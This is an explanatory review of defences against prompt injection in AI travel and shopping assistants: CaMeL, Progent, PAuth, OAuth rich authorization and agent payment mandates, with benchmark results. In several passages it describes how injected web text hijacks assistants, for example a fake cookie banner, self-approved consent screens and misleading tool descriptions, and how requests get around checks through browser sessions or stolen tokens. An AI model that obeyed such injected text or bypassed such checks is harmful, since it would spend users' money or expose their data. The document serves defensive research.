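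The most recent test of CaMeL, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist assistants under a coordinating assistant. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL, the coordinator had pasted outside text into its instructions to a specialist, whose planner then treated the text as the user's own words. In the Lisbon task, this could make a seller's description of a flight part of an instruction to the calendar assistant. When the researchers made the coordinator send instructions and outside data separately, no attack succeeded.

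CaMeL ran without data policies in these tests, so the figures show how well it keeps injected text from adding actions. They don't measure whether it would keep a false address off Ana's invitation.

AgentDojo's attacks so rarely succeed against the newest models that the benchmark can measure little further improvement. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work, and AgentDojo's designers call its attacks relatively simple. *Kairos* (2026) presents another check outside the model and gives separate figures for the two settings closest to the Lisbon request, with the older GPT-4.1 as the assistant.

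| Defence | Travel: attacks that succeeded | Travel: tasks completed under attack | Workspace: attacks that succeeded | Workspace: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 64.3% | 5.8% | 76.2% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 2.1% | 87.1% | 2.1% | 78.3% |
| Kairos | 0.7% | 76.4% | 0.0% | 85.4% |

Kairos stopped nearly all the attacks and helped the assistant finish more tasks, presumably because an assistant that follows an injection often neglects the user's request. But repeating the request worked almost as well against these attacks, and the assistant completed more of the travel tasks that way. The case for an outside check therefore depends mostly on attackers who try harder. A persuasive page may lead the assistant to ignore a reminder, but a rule about the guest list would still block a stranger's address.

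#### What the defences cost

An assistant completes fewer tasks under CaMeL than under Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of both on all of AgentDojo. With no attack present, the assistant finished 59 of 97 tasks under Progent and 29 under CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The exact counts should be read with some caution, because the rerun used adapted versions of both programs and *SecureClaw* proposes a competing defence. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which also proposes a competing defence, found that under attack an assistant with Progent completed 88.5% of workspace tasks but only 59.7% of banking tasks.

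How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model that does the planning. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints older figures in which CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini-high. The loss is smaller with newer models, but it remains. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

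Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the Lisbon search shows that the only nonstop flight needs a separate seat reservation, an ordinary assistant can reserve a seat, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner thought of it in advance. In some maintenance tasks, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued anyway. A travel plan could buy a ticket for the wrong date, 13 March, in the same way. A Progent rule that specifies the correct date would block that purchase, so it could be useful to combine the two designs.

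CaMeL completes even fewer tasks when its data policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it then completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. A similar system completed 15 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its designers observed that many of the tasks need data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow, and they suggest asking the user to confirm such steps. In the Lisbon example, the assistant might ask the user one question about Ana's address.

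### A hijacked assistant and actual damage

An attack success rate combines two events, the assistant choosing a harmful action and a service carrying it out. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates them. Ordinary comparisons run the model again for each kind of access, so it may choose to delete a file in one run and read it in the next. Hagverdiyev let the model read the injected text and choose an action once, then reset the simulated service to its earlier state and submitted the identical request under each kind of access.

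One of the four kinds was a broad token with no limit on actions. The other three allowed only the actions and resources the task needed, but enforced this in different ways. The experiment used five small models that run on a local computer and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and repeated each scenario ten times.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid decisions after reading the injected text | 6,374 |
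| Decisions outside the task | 2,054 |
| Of these, carried out with the broad token | 1,649 |
| Of these, carried out under each of the three limited kinds of access | 0 |

The models were hijacked equally often under all four kinds of access, because each kind was tested on the same frozen decisions. The limits changed only what happened after those decisions. They blocked no request that the task permitted. The other 405 decisions outside the task failed even with the broad token, so those failures can't be attributed to the limits.

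Hagverdiyev says that the zero is what a correctly enforced limit should produce. The more informative number is 1,649, which counts how often broad access turned a bad decision into an action. The experiment can't show how often real limits would be wrong, since a researcher wrote the permitted actions for every task by hand. In a smaller trial on six AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under broad access and in none of 24 under limited access. But the model completed its task in only five of the broad-access runs and six of the limited-access runs, so the trial reveals little about how often limits would prevent the assistant from finishing a task.

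In an earlier pilot, a model paid a legitimate bill twice, and the limit allowed it because both payments went to a permitted payee.

In this study, the simulated service did the checking. A program in front of the service could make the same comparison, but only for requests that pass through it.

### Who runs the check, and what gets around it

The company that makes the assistant will often run the check as well, as Meta does with Muse and Sentinel. The user then has to trust one company with both, and the airline can't tell whether anyone checked a request. A company that wants its assistant to finish bookings may also prefer rules that rarely interfere. Progent partly solves this, because a user can run it as a proxy, a separate program that relays the assistant's traffic. Shi and colleagues did this with an existing agent by changing the addresses in its settings, without changing its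 code. That would suit someone who runs OpenClaw at home. The proxy can't control tools built into the assistant that bypass it, though, and a user can't install it inside Meta's cloud.

The token also stays broad. A thief who copies it can send calls straight to Google, where no Progent rule applies. Storing the token in the checking program, out of the model's reach, stops an injection from extracting it but doesn't help if someone breaks into that program. Tying the token to a secret key protects it better. One of Hagverdiyev's limited kinds of access did this with DPoP, a standard in which every request carries a proof made with the key, and it rejected a stolen token when the key was missing. But the calendar or airline has to verify the proof, so this method loses the advantage of needing no change at the service. PAuth also loses it, because it has services enforce limits drawn from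 the task.

Clicks in a browser are harder to check than tool calls. A call to `create_event` lists the guests, while a click gives only a position on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position. Progent doesn't cover clicks. This weakens the main argument for the approach, because an airline that has changed nothing may offer no booking tool, so the assistant has to click through its website.

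One reply is to check the web requests that the browser sends, which contain more information than the clicks do. Foerster and colleagues instead adapted CaMeL so that the planner writes out every click in advance, with branches for cookie banners and other surprises. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of computer use. An attacker can still exploit the branches. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the assistant clicked it because the plan included a branch for cookie banners.

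Finally, rules written in advance can block steps the user would want. If the airline requires a seat choice before payment and no rule mentions seats, Progent stops the booking until someone approves an expansion of the rules. Only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but users may approve them without reading. Shi and colleagues tested the worst case by approving everything automatically while attackers aimed their text at the model that updates the rules, and attack success rose only slightly. Progent also lets the user set approval separately for each tool. For the Lisbon trip, the user could let the rules for searching and choosing seats loosen automatically but require approval for any change that affects who gets paid or invited.

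## The case for making each service check each action against the task

A program such as Progent can block an invitation only if the request passes through it. If the assistant also controls a signed-in browser, or a thief copies the calendar token, the calendar may receive unchecked requests. Whatever route a request takes, it must still reach the calendar service or the airline, so another approach is for each service to compare the requests it receives with the user's task.

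The service also can't judge how reliable the assistant is. An airline doesn't know which model the assistant runs, what the model has read, or whether its maker has put a checking program in front of it. Reliability can vary widely between models. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, a broad token let the assistant carry out a harmful action in 8.9% of valid decisions with one small model and 37.8% with another. With narrower limits, the simulated service refused those actions from all five models without having to identify the model.

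### Putting the details into the grant

OAuth already has a way to request something more specific than a scope. It comes from Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 9396. A program that follows it sends a field called `authorization_details`, which describes what the program wants to do. The standard's main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. For the Lisbon trip, a calendar that supported the standard might accept this:

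```
{
  "type": "https://calendar.example/new_event",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "main-calendar",
  "start": "2027-03-12",
  "end": "2027-03-17",
  "attendees": ["ana@example.com"],
  "guestsCanInviteOthers": false
}
```

The first three field names come from the standard. The others come from Google's calendar, and the type is invented, because each service has to define its own types and decide what they may contain. The service shows the details to the user on its consent screen. If the user accepts, the service issues a token tied to those details. If the assistant then tries to create an event with two guests, the calendar can compare the call with the details and reject it.

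The user would see Ana's address on the consent screen, whereas an ordinary scope shows only a permission to edit events. The user could also fill in details the assistant had left open, such as which calendar to use, and the service could add them to the grant. A service has to return an error if it receives a type or field it doesn't recognise, so it can't ignore the guest list and grant everything else.

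The example still doesn't limit how many events the assistant may create, so the assistant could invite Ana to the same trip fifty times unless the calendar's type also included a count.

Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard with open banking and electronic signatures in mind, and most of their examples concern payments and account data. The calendar permissions that Google and Microsoft list for developers are ordinary scopes, none of which has a field for a guest. A service that supports the standard lists its authorization types in `authorization_details_types_supported`, so a developer can check whether any cover events or bookings.

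### Why finer permissions may not be enough

Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why services can't solve the problem by offering finer scopes.

Each added detail multiplies the number of scopes. An airline that flies to 50 cities, on 300 dates, with 20 price bands would need 300,000 scopes, even without the return date and the traveller's name. Amounts are continuous, so if the closest price band to the Lisbon budget were "up to $750", the assistant could overspend by $50. Some values also don't exist when the user gives permission. If a user asks the assistant to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody can write the amount into a scope until the bank has looked up the balance.

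RFC 9396 handles the first two problems better than a list of scopes does. An airline could define one type with fields for the airports, dates, number of stops and maximum price, and the assistant could fill in exactly $700. Sharma and colleagues reply that the standard requires every value to be fixed when the user consents, so a task with several steps needs several consent screens. This causes little trouble for buying the Lisbon ticket, because all the conditions are known at the start. But the calendar event should match the ticket the assistant actually buys, so its details can't be fixed in advance. The same problem would arise if the user had asked for the cheapest flight, since that depends on the search results. The argument about computed values is the strongest of the three.

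### PAuth: each service works out which calls to expect

Sharma and colleagues propose a system called Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization, or PAuth. The user approves one written request, and each service works out which calls the request implies. They compare this to buying a house through an escrow company. The buyer signs a contract, and the inspector, the lender and the seller then deal with the escrow company without asking the buyer to approve each step. PAuth adds a safeguard against a dishonest middleman by having each service check the assistant's calls against the request.

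In the main example, the user asks the assistant to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

1. The user signs the text of the request so that the assistant can't alter it. Citi and Chase both receive the signed text.
2. Each bank gives the text to its own language model, together with descriptions of the tools at both banks. The model translates the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. If the model can't produce a valid program after two retries, the bank authorizes nothing.
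3. An ordinary program then keeps only the parts that affect one particular call. The result is called a slice, and it describes the call that the bank should expect. Citi's slice is a request for the user's balance. Chase's slice looks roughly like the code below.
4. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that ties the value to the call that produced it.
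5. The assistant asks Chase to make the payment and passes on Citi's envelope. Chase checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, divides by four and accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi card.

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my_citi_card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my_chase_account, my_citi_card, balance / 4)
```

If an injection makes the assistant request $301, Chase stops the payment because the amount doesn't match the slice, and asks the user whether to approve it. Chase would also stop a $300 payment to somebody called John. The assistant can't justify a $1,000 payment by claiming that the balance was $4,000, because it can't forge Citi's signature. An ordinary OAuth grant for transfers would have allowed all of these payments.

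Only the second step uses a language model, so once a bank has its slice, it gives the same answer to the same call every time. The bank's model also never reads emails or web pages, where most injections would be.

### The Lisbon request under PAuth

Suppose the user changes the Lisbon request to ask for the cheapest nonstop flight under $700. The airline's slice might be:

```
let flights = airline.search("BOS", "LIS", "2027-03-12", "2027-03-16")
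let suitable = filter(flights, stops == 0 and total_usd < 700)
let choice = min(suitable, by total_usd)
assert choice is not None
airline.buy(choice.id, user)
```

If the search returns nonstop flights at $640 and $690, the airline accepts only the purchase at $640. If the cheapest nonstop flight costs $720, it rejects the purchase. Sharma and colleagues tested a similar request for the cheapest item under $80 from an online shop. The bank released the money only after checking the shop's signed product list, the price, the addition to the cart and the cart's total.

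The calendar could use the airline's envelope in the same way. The calendar's slice would take the event's dates from the signed record of the ticket sale. If the assistant tried to create the event before buying the ticket, or with the wrong dates, the calendar would stop and prompt the user.

Some requests fit this scheme less well.

| What the user asks for | Can a service check it? |
|---|---|
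| Boston to Lisbon, nonstop, 12 to 16 March | Yes, against fixed values |
| Under $700 in all | Yes for what the airline charges, but not for a fee that the user's bank adds later |
| The cheapest flight | Yes, among the airlines whose signed search results the slice includes |
| Ana as the only invitee | Yes, if the request gives her address or a contacts service signs it |
| A pleasant hotel near the venue | No |

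No service can compute which hotel is pleasant, so PAuth's translation puts a placeholder that matches no value where the hotel would go. The hotel's booking system then has to ask the user about whatever the assistant chose. The assistant can avoid this question by choosing a hotel first and rewriting the request, with the hotel's name highlighted, for the user to sign. Sharma and colleagues suggest this for an email address the assistant has to look up in a file. Either way, the user makes the decision. If an attacker has manipulated the assistant through a hotel's web page, the highlighted name is the attacker's choice, and the user has to notice the problem.

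### What the tests measured

Sharma and colleagues built the AuthBench benchmark by adapting AgentDojo's tasks and adding five shopping tasks. Of its 100 tasks, 20 concern travel and 40 concern email, calendars and files. It also includes 634 tool calls that go against the user's request. Some change an amount or a recipient, some use a tool the task doesn't need, and some skip a condition such as a budget check.

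| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Wrong calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Wording with the missing details added | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same in AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, where the services ran as separate servers and sent each other signed envelopes over a network. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs, and three other models also made no errors on the parts of the benchmark they were tested on. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes.

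Forty-four tasks needed at least three calls, and 26 needed at least five. PAuth would therefore save users many approvals, including approvals of figures they had never seen, such as an intermediate balance.

The perfect score against the 634 wrong calls shows little more than that the translation was right and the software worked. Once a slice is correct, a simple comparison will catch every call that differs from it, such as one with a different amount. Most of the tasks came from AgentDojo, but the researchers wrote the shopping tasks, the added details and the wrong calls themselves, and no outside attacker looked for weaknesses in the translation.

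The 71 tasks that passed with their original wording are a better guide to daily use. The other 29 left something out or referred the assistant to another source. One asked for a calendar reminder on 15 October to book a table but gave no time, and the revised version specified 18:00 to 19:00. Real requests often have similar gaps. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user or the assistant has resolved it before the request reaches the services.

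A "stopped" call is one that PAuth asks the user about, since it never refuses a call outright. A question such as "Do you want to transfer $301 to Citi?" is specific enough for a user to answer correctly, but a user who remembers asking for a payment of about that size could press yes by mistake. None of the 634 tests included a person who could make that mistake.

A service could instead send the refusal back to the assistant and let it try again. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, assistants got one more decision after a refusal, and they chose a permitted action or no action in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of limit. This suggests that the user wouldn't have to deal with every mistake, though it doesn't show that the assistants finished the task.

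### What PAuth asks of the services

Each service has to run or pay for a language model to translate every request. In the tests, this cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task. That is trivial for an airline that sells a $640 ticket. But an assistant that compares ten airlines would make all ten pay for a translation, and at most one would get the sale.

Each service also has to read the user's request. Sharma and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because a service can't check whether an assistant is following a task that the service hasn't seen. In their implementation, a relay program sends the request to every connected service, even those the task doesn't need. If the user had connected a workplace chat service, it would also receive the request about the trip to Lisbon with Ana.

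For a purchase, this means the airline would learn that the user is willing to pay up to $700. If its cheapest ticket normally costs $640, it might charge $690. PAuth would allow the sale, since an envelope proves that the airline quoted a price but not that the price is fair. A user could leave the limit out of the text and ask their bank to enforce it, but then the airline couldn't check it.

The language model is another weak point. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will nearly always lead to an unnecessary question rather than an unauthorized purchase, because the mistaken rule would have to match a wrong call exactly to let it through. This is persuasive if the errors are random, but less so if the assistant and the airline misread the request in the same way, which could easily happen if they use the same model. If both took "$700 in all" to mean the fare alone, the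 airline would accept a $690 ticket that also required a $70 bag fee.

They also say that nobody can inject instructions into the service's model, because it has no access to outside data. But the model reads descriptions of the tools at every connected service, and Surapani and colleagues list misleading tool descriptions among the threats assistants face. A dishonest hotel might try to write a description that changes how the airline translates the request. The airline could reduce this risk by reading descriptions only from services it recognises.

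PAuth leaves some problems to the services by design. It doesn't hold a price between the search and the purchase. It also doesn't prevent an assistant from repeating a permitted call from another session, so the airline needs its own protection against selling the ticket twice.

### Simpler checks

A service can make some useful checks without translating the user's words. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) addresses the problem that an assistant controlling a browser can press the button on a consent screen itself. Text on a web page can lead it to grant a stranger's program access to the user's account. The paper proposes that the service receive, before the assistant starts, a fixed record of which program may get access to which account. When someone submits the consent form, the service completes it only if the program and account match the record.

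An ordinary program can extract this record from the user's request, or the application can supply it directly. If the request doesn't mention granting access, the record is empty and the service refuses every approval. For the Lisbon trip, that would stop a hotel page from getting the assistant to connect the user's calendar to an unknown program. However, the check takes the scope from the consent form, so if the user asked to connect a trip-planning program and that program requested the whole calendar, the check would allow it.

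*AID-Guard* (2026) replaces the written request with a form. A language model may propose the list of permitted actions, but the list takes effect only after the user reviews and signs it. A gateway then checks each action, including where each value came from, against the signed list. The airline doesn't need a language model, but somebody has to write a precise description of every operation in advance, and the user has to read a form longer than the one-sentence Lisbon request. The gateway also sits in front of the service, so a request that reaches the airline by another route avoids the check.

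Limiting how many times an action can be used requires a record of earlier calls. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of sending a report to Alice at most once. Its program finds her address in a designated directory and blocks a second attempt before it reaches the mail tool. Failed attempts also count toward the limit, which is sensible for an email that must not go out twice but too strict for buying a ticket on a website that may time out.

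### Standards that would carry a task

If every airline and calendar service described tasks in its own way, an assistant would need to support all of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is the natural place to agree on one format. Several people have submitted drafts this year. None of those below is a standard, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone replaces it.

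*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) comes closest to a single-task limit. The assistant submits a structured description of the task, and the authorization server determines which RFC 9396 authorization details the task needs. The user approves the task once, and the server records it as a mission. Every token the assistant receives carries the permitted authorization details and a reference to the mission. When the mission expires or the user cancels it, the server stops issuing tokens, though any already issued may keep working until they expire.

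This would greatly reduce standing access. A Lisbon mission could end once the ticket is booked and the event is on the calendar, while today's refresh token might still work in June. McGuinness also recommends a separate mission for each task. But he leaves judging whether an action serves the mission's purpose to another, optional layer, which he says assistants need if they take consequential actions on their own. The draft also doesn't specify how a server should turn a task into details, so two servers might permit different things for the same request. And every service sees the same mission identifier, which McGuinness chose to make auditing easier, so an airline and a hotel could tell that they were dealing with the same trip.

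In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) proposes a new system instead of an extension to OAuth, whose 2012 standard he edited. Each assistant signs its requests with its own cryptographic key, so it doesn't have to register with every service in advance. The draft also includes missions. In the earlier *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), the assistant proposes what it intends to do, a separate authority approves the proposal, and each later authorization has to fit it. In the newer draft, Hardt writes that missions are not a policy language. A mission may therefore give the authority a basis for judging requests, but it isn't a list of conditions that a calendar could check automatically.

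*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the assistant adds up all the scopes a task will need and asks for them on one screen. The Lisbon user would see one request for the calendar, the airline and the payment account. This saves time, but it grants every permission before the first step, and the request does not mention Ana or $700.

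Other drafts are further from a working limit. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines existing OAuth extensions with policies and evidence of the user's consent. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists what OAuth lacks for AI agents so that others can design extensions.

Many assistants now reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *Mandato* (2026), MCP uses OAuth to control the connection and deliberately leaves further rules to whoever builds the software. Recent versions can track the progress of a long-running task, but this tracking doesn't limit what the assistant may do.

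The table applies these proposals to one simple case, in which the assistant tries to add a stranger to Ana's event.

| Proposal | Would the calendar refuse the stranger? |
|---|---|
| RFC 9396 | Yes, if the calendar has defined a field for guests |
| McGuinness's missions | Yes, on the same condition |
| Hardt's missions | Only if the authority or the calendar checks the guest list |
| Jia and Peng's combined consent | No |
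| MCP | Only if the developer of the calendar's MCP server adds the check |

### Why services may be slow to change

The user gets the full benefit of PAuth only if several services adopt it. Suppose the calendar adopts it but the airline doesn't. The calendar can check that Ana is the only guest, because her address is in the request, but it can't check that the event matches the ticket, because the airline hasn't signed anything. The assistant can also still buy any ticket through the airline's website. Sharma and colleagues let each service join at any time, but a service that hasn't joined still accepts calls as before.

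So the first service to adopt PAuth would provide some protection, mostly to the user and mainly for limits with fixed values. The service would do most of the work, since it would pay for the translation and handle users' questions about stopped calls, and it might lose sales to a competitor that never interrupts anyone.

A service must also deal with older ways of reaching it, such as its website. If an airline checks assistants' API calls but still lets assistants use a signed-in browser session, a hijacked assistant can avoid the check by using the browser. The airline could check actions on its website too, but people who use the site themselves haven't submitted a task to compare their actions with. The airline would therefore have to know which sessions belong to assistants, and it can't tell that from a browser cookie.

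Services need a shared vocabulary for describing an approved task before they can enforce it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that none is widely adopted. RFC 9396 leaves each service to define its own types, and according to Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, it gives programs no standard way to find out what a type contains. Developers have to make separate arrangements with each service. Zehavi proposes that services publish descriptions of their types and return an error that explains which details are missing. An assistant could then learn how to specify a price limit to an airline it hasn't used before, if the airline has a field for one.

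MCP may make adoption easier, because PAuth's software can attach to an existing MCP server without changes to its tools. But there are many tools to cover. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories.

For a website that won't add its own checks, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organization run a trusted proxy. The proxy would hold the user's OAuth tokens, derive the slices, check the calls and pass on those that fit. The Lisbon user could then benefit without waiting for the airline to add checks, if the airline offers OAuth. But the user would again depend on a program outside the service, and anyone who broke into it would get tokens with the usual broad scopes. Sharma and colleagues recommend the proxy only for sites of ordinary sensitivity and say that more sensitive sites, presumably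 including banks, should do the checking themselves.

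## The case for putting the limit in the payment

Even if an airline adds no checks for assistants, it still has to collect the fare. When it charges a card, the card's bank receives the amount, the seller's identity and the card's expiry date, and can refuse the charge. The bank can do this whether the assistant used an API or the airline's website, and even if an injection chose the flight. If the user gives the assistant a card that can pay $700 once, instead of one with a $10,000 credit limit, the bank's ordinary check caps the price of the trip. Of the limits in the Lisbon request, the price is therefore the closest to working today.

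European payment law already ties a customer's approval to a single payment, a requirement called dynamic linking. With some exemptions, such as for small purchases, a customer who confirms an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code works only for that amount and payee. An assistant with a code for paying an airline $640 couldn't use it to pay $900 or to pay a fake travel agency. But the code doesn't limit what the money buys, and the customer has to be there to confirm.

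### Single-use cards

Muse can pay with a card that works only once. Meta gets these cards from Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the process for developers. For the Lisbon ticket, it would go roughly like this.

1. The assistant finds a $640 flight and sends Link a spend request with the amount, the airline's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters.
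2. The user has 30 minutes to approve the request with a passkey, face or fingerprint.
3. Link places a hold for that amount on the user's own card and gives the assistant the number of a single-use card. In Stripe's sample, the card is valid until 12 hours after the assistant made the request.
4. The assistant enters the number in the airline's payment form.
5. If the airline tries to charge more than the user approved, the assistant has to make a new request. Once a payment succeeds, the card can't make another.

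The airline needs no new software, because it receives an ordinary card number. An injection can't make the assistant leak the user's real card number, since the assistant never has it. Link offers the wallet to people who opened their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore.

However, the assistant fills in the amount, so Link can't check it against the user's $700 ceiling. If an injection makes the assistant request $900, the user has to notice the higher amount. The assistant also writes the explanation and the list of items on the approval screen. Hossain and colleagues' design avoids this by taking the details from a separate monitor. Link warns users that they approve only the amount, and that they are responsible for the purchase even if the assistant buys a different product from the one it showed them.

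Suppose the user approves a card for the full $700, to leave room for a bag fee, and the assistant then makes various mistakes.

| What the assistant does | Does the $700 card stop it? |
|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and a bag for $710 in one charge | Yes |
| Tries to buy a second ticket with the same card | Yes |
| Buys a $640 ticket to London | No |
| Buys a $640 ticket that leaves on 13 March | No |
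| Buys a nonrefundable ticket | No |
| Buys the ticket in an attacker's name | No |
| Spends the user's airline miles | No |
| Pays $900 with a card saved in the airline account | No, because the single-use card isn't involved |
| Invites forty strangers to the calendar event | No, because an invitation costs nothing |

The saved card is the easiest of these gaps to close. If the user deletes it from the airline account before giving the assistant the login, the single-use card is the only card left there. Miles are harder to protect because the airline holds the balance, so spending them doesn't go through a bank.

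Even the first row isn't completely certain. Link tells users to contact support if a seller charges more than they approved, which suggests this can happen.

### Payment tokens with a seller and an expiry time

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, replaces the card number with a token that carries its own limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains that the seller's payment company issues the token, and OpenAI passes it to the seller when the user completes the purchase. The example in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* has six limits, which for a $640 ticket might read:

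```
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 64000,
  "currency": "usd",
  "merchant_id": "example_airline",
  "checkout_session_id": "lisbon_trip",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The amount is in cents. The token names one seller and one checkout session, so a thief who copied it couldn't spend it at another shop. But the token records the session only as an identifier. If the airline's website let the assistant replace Lisbon with Lima in the same session, at the same price, all six values would stay the same. The seller's system has to prevent that change.

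According to Adyen, a payment company that supports this protocol, the request for a token carries a signature made with HMAC, a method in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. The signature shows that the request came from the assistant's company and that nobody altered it on the way. The user doesn't sign anything, so the payment company has to trust the assistant's company when it says the user approved the purchase. Checkout.com, another payment company, offers a similar token service, which *Agentic Commerce Protocol* labels a beta.

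### Signed mandates

A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorized an assistant to buy. A seller or payment company can check it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses mandates, in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work to standardize AP2 is continuing in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides each purchase between two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. If the user is present, buying the Lisbon ticket would take these steps.

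1. The airline signs a checkout, which is its record of the order and the price.
2. A trusted screen shows the purchase to the user. This screen can't rely on a language model.
3. The user approves, and the user's key signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the airline's checkout, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
4. The user's credential provider, such as a wallet company, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
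5. The airline checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout, and then charges the user.

This goes further than dynamic linking, because the signature covers the order as well as the amount and the payee. If an injection replaced the Lisbon flight with one to Lima after the user approved the order, the hash would no longer match and the airline would have to refuse. AP2 requires ordinary code to do all of these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model.

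AP2 doesn't specify what the checkout contains. The sample in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* is for a pair of sneakers and includes the shop's return policy, so an airline could include its refund terms, along with the route, dates and traveller's name. If the airline included only "1 flight, $640", the user's signature would cover only that.

After the airline issues the ticket, AP2 has no step for comparing it with the signed checkout. The airline's receipt confirms the sale and may include an order number, but it does not include an itinerary. If the ticket has the wrong date, the user or a program that reads the ticket has to detect the error. The signed checkout would then be good evidence in a dispute, although AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep the records and how to use them.

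The user's own signature is also optional. AP2 lets the assistant's company sign for the user if the companies that check the mandate list it as a trusted provider. Those companies then have only the signing company's word that the user saw the screen. One company may also run the assistant, the trusted screen and the wallet, and a failure there could then affect all three.

### The Travelport booking

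Mastercard's own scheme, Verifiable Intent, combines the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the assistant and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance. The record is a chain of signed credentials, running from the payment credential's provider to the user and then to the assistant, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. Each link can narrow what the next may do, for example by setting a price range. Fintech News Singapore reported that Mastercard developed the scheme with Google, made it compatible with AP2, and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for payments by assistants.

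In November 2026 Mastercard used it to sell a real plane ticket. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports that a travel assistant from Booked AI found a current offer from a major international airline through Travelport, which connects airlines with ticket sellers. The customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation. Agent Pay then supplied a payment token, while another company, Basis Theory, stored the real card number where the assistant couldn't see it. The airline took the payment directly, and the ticket went through the usual airline and Travelport systems.

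Verifiable Intent linked the customer's approval to the payment. The Paypers and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Agent AI w roli sprzedawcy biletów lotniczych*) report that the payment would not have gone ahead if the details had differed from what the customer approved, and that another purchase would have needed a new approval.

The booking shows that an airline can sell to an assistant through existing ticketing and payment systems while a card network checks the customer's approval. But it was a single successful purchase, and neither account describes an attempt to pay for the wrong flight or lists which details the system compared. If it compared only the airline and the amount, the system would have accepted a ticket for the wrong day at the same fare. The customer had already approved the specific flight that was booked, so the booking didn't test whether the system could enforce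 a ceiling while the customer was away.

Other companies also keep the customer involved. Mindtrip (2026) announced in May that travellers could find a flight in its chat and pay there with PayPal. The travel site Trip.com has demonstrated an assistant that uses Mastercard's tools to sell attraction tickets and other travel extras. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Trip.com pilot agentic commerce for travel* gives early 2027 as the expected commercial launch date.

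### When the customer is absent

A user who isn't present at the time of purchase can't approve the exact amount and payee. If the user asks the assistant to buy a Lisbon ticket once the fare falls below $700, nobody knows in advance which airline will be cheapest or what it will charge. The user has to approve conditions instead, and somebody has to check the eventual purchase against them.

AP2 handles this with open mandates, which contain the user's conditions and the assistant's public key. The user signs them before leaving. When the assistant finds a ticket, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The credential provider then checks the price and the payee against the user's conditions, and the airline checks the order. The payment conditions come from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, and the order conditions come from its checkout counterpart.

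| Part of the Lisbon request | AP2 condition |
|---|---|
| No more than $700 | A price range, or a budget for repeated payments |
| An approved airline | A list of allowed sellers |
| One ticket | A quantity of one |
| Boston to Lisbon, nonstop, 12 to 16 March | None, apart from a list of acceptable items |
| A ticket in the user's name | None |
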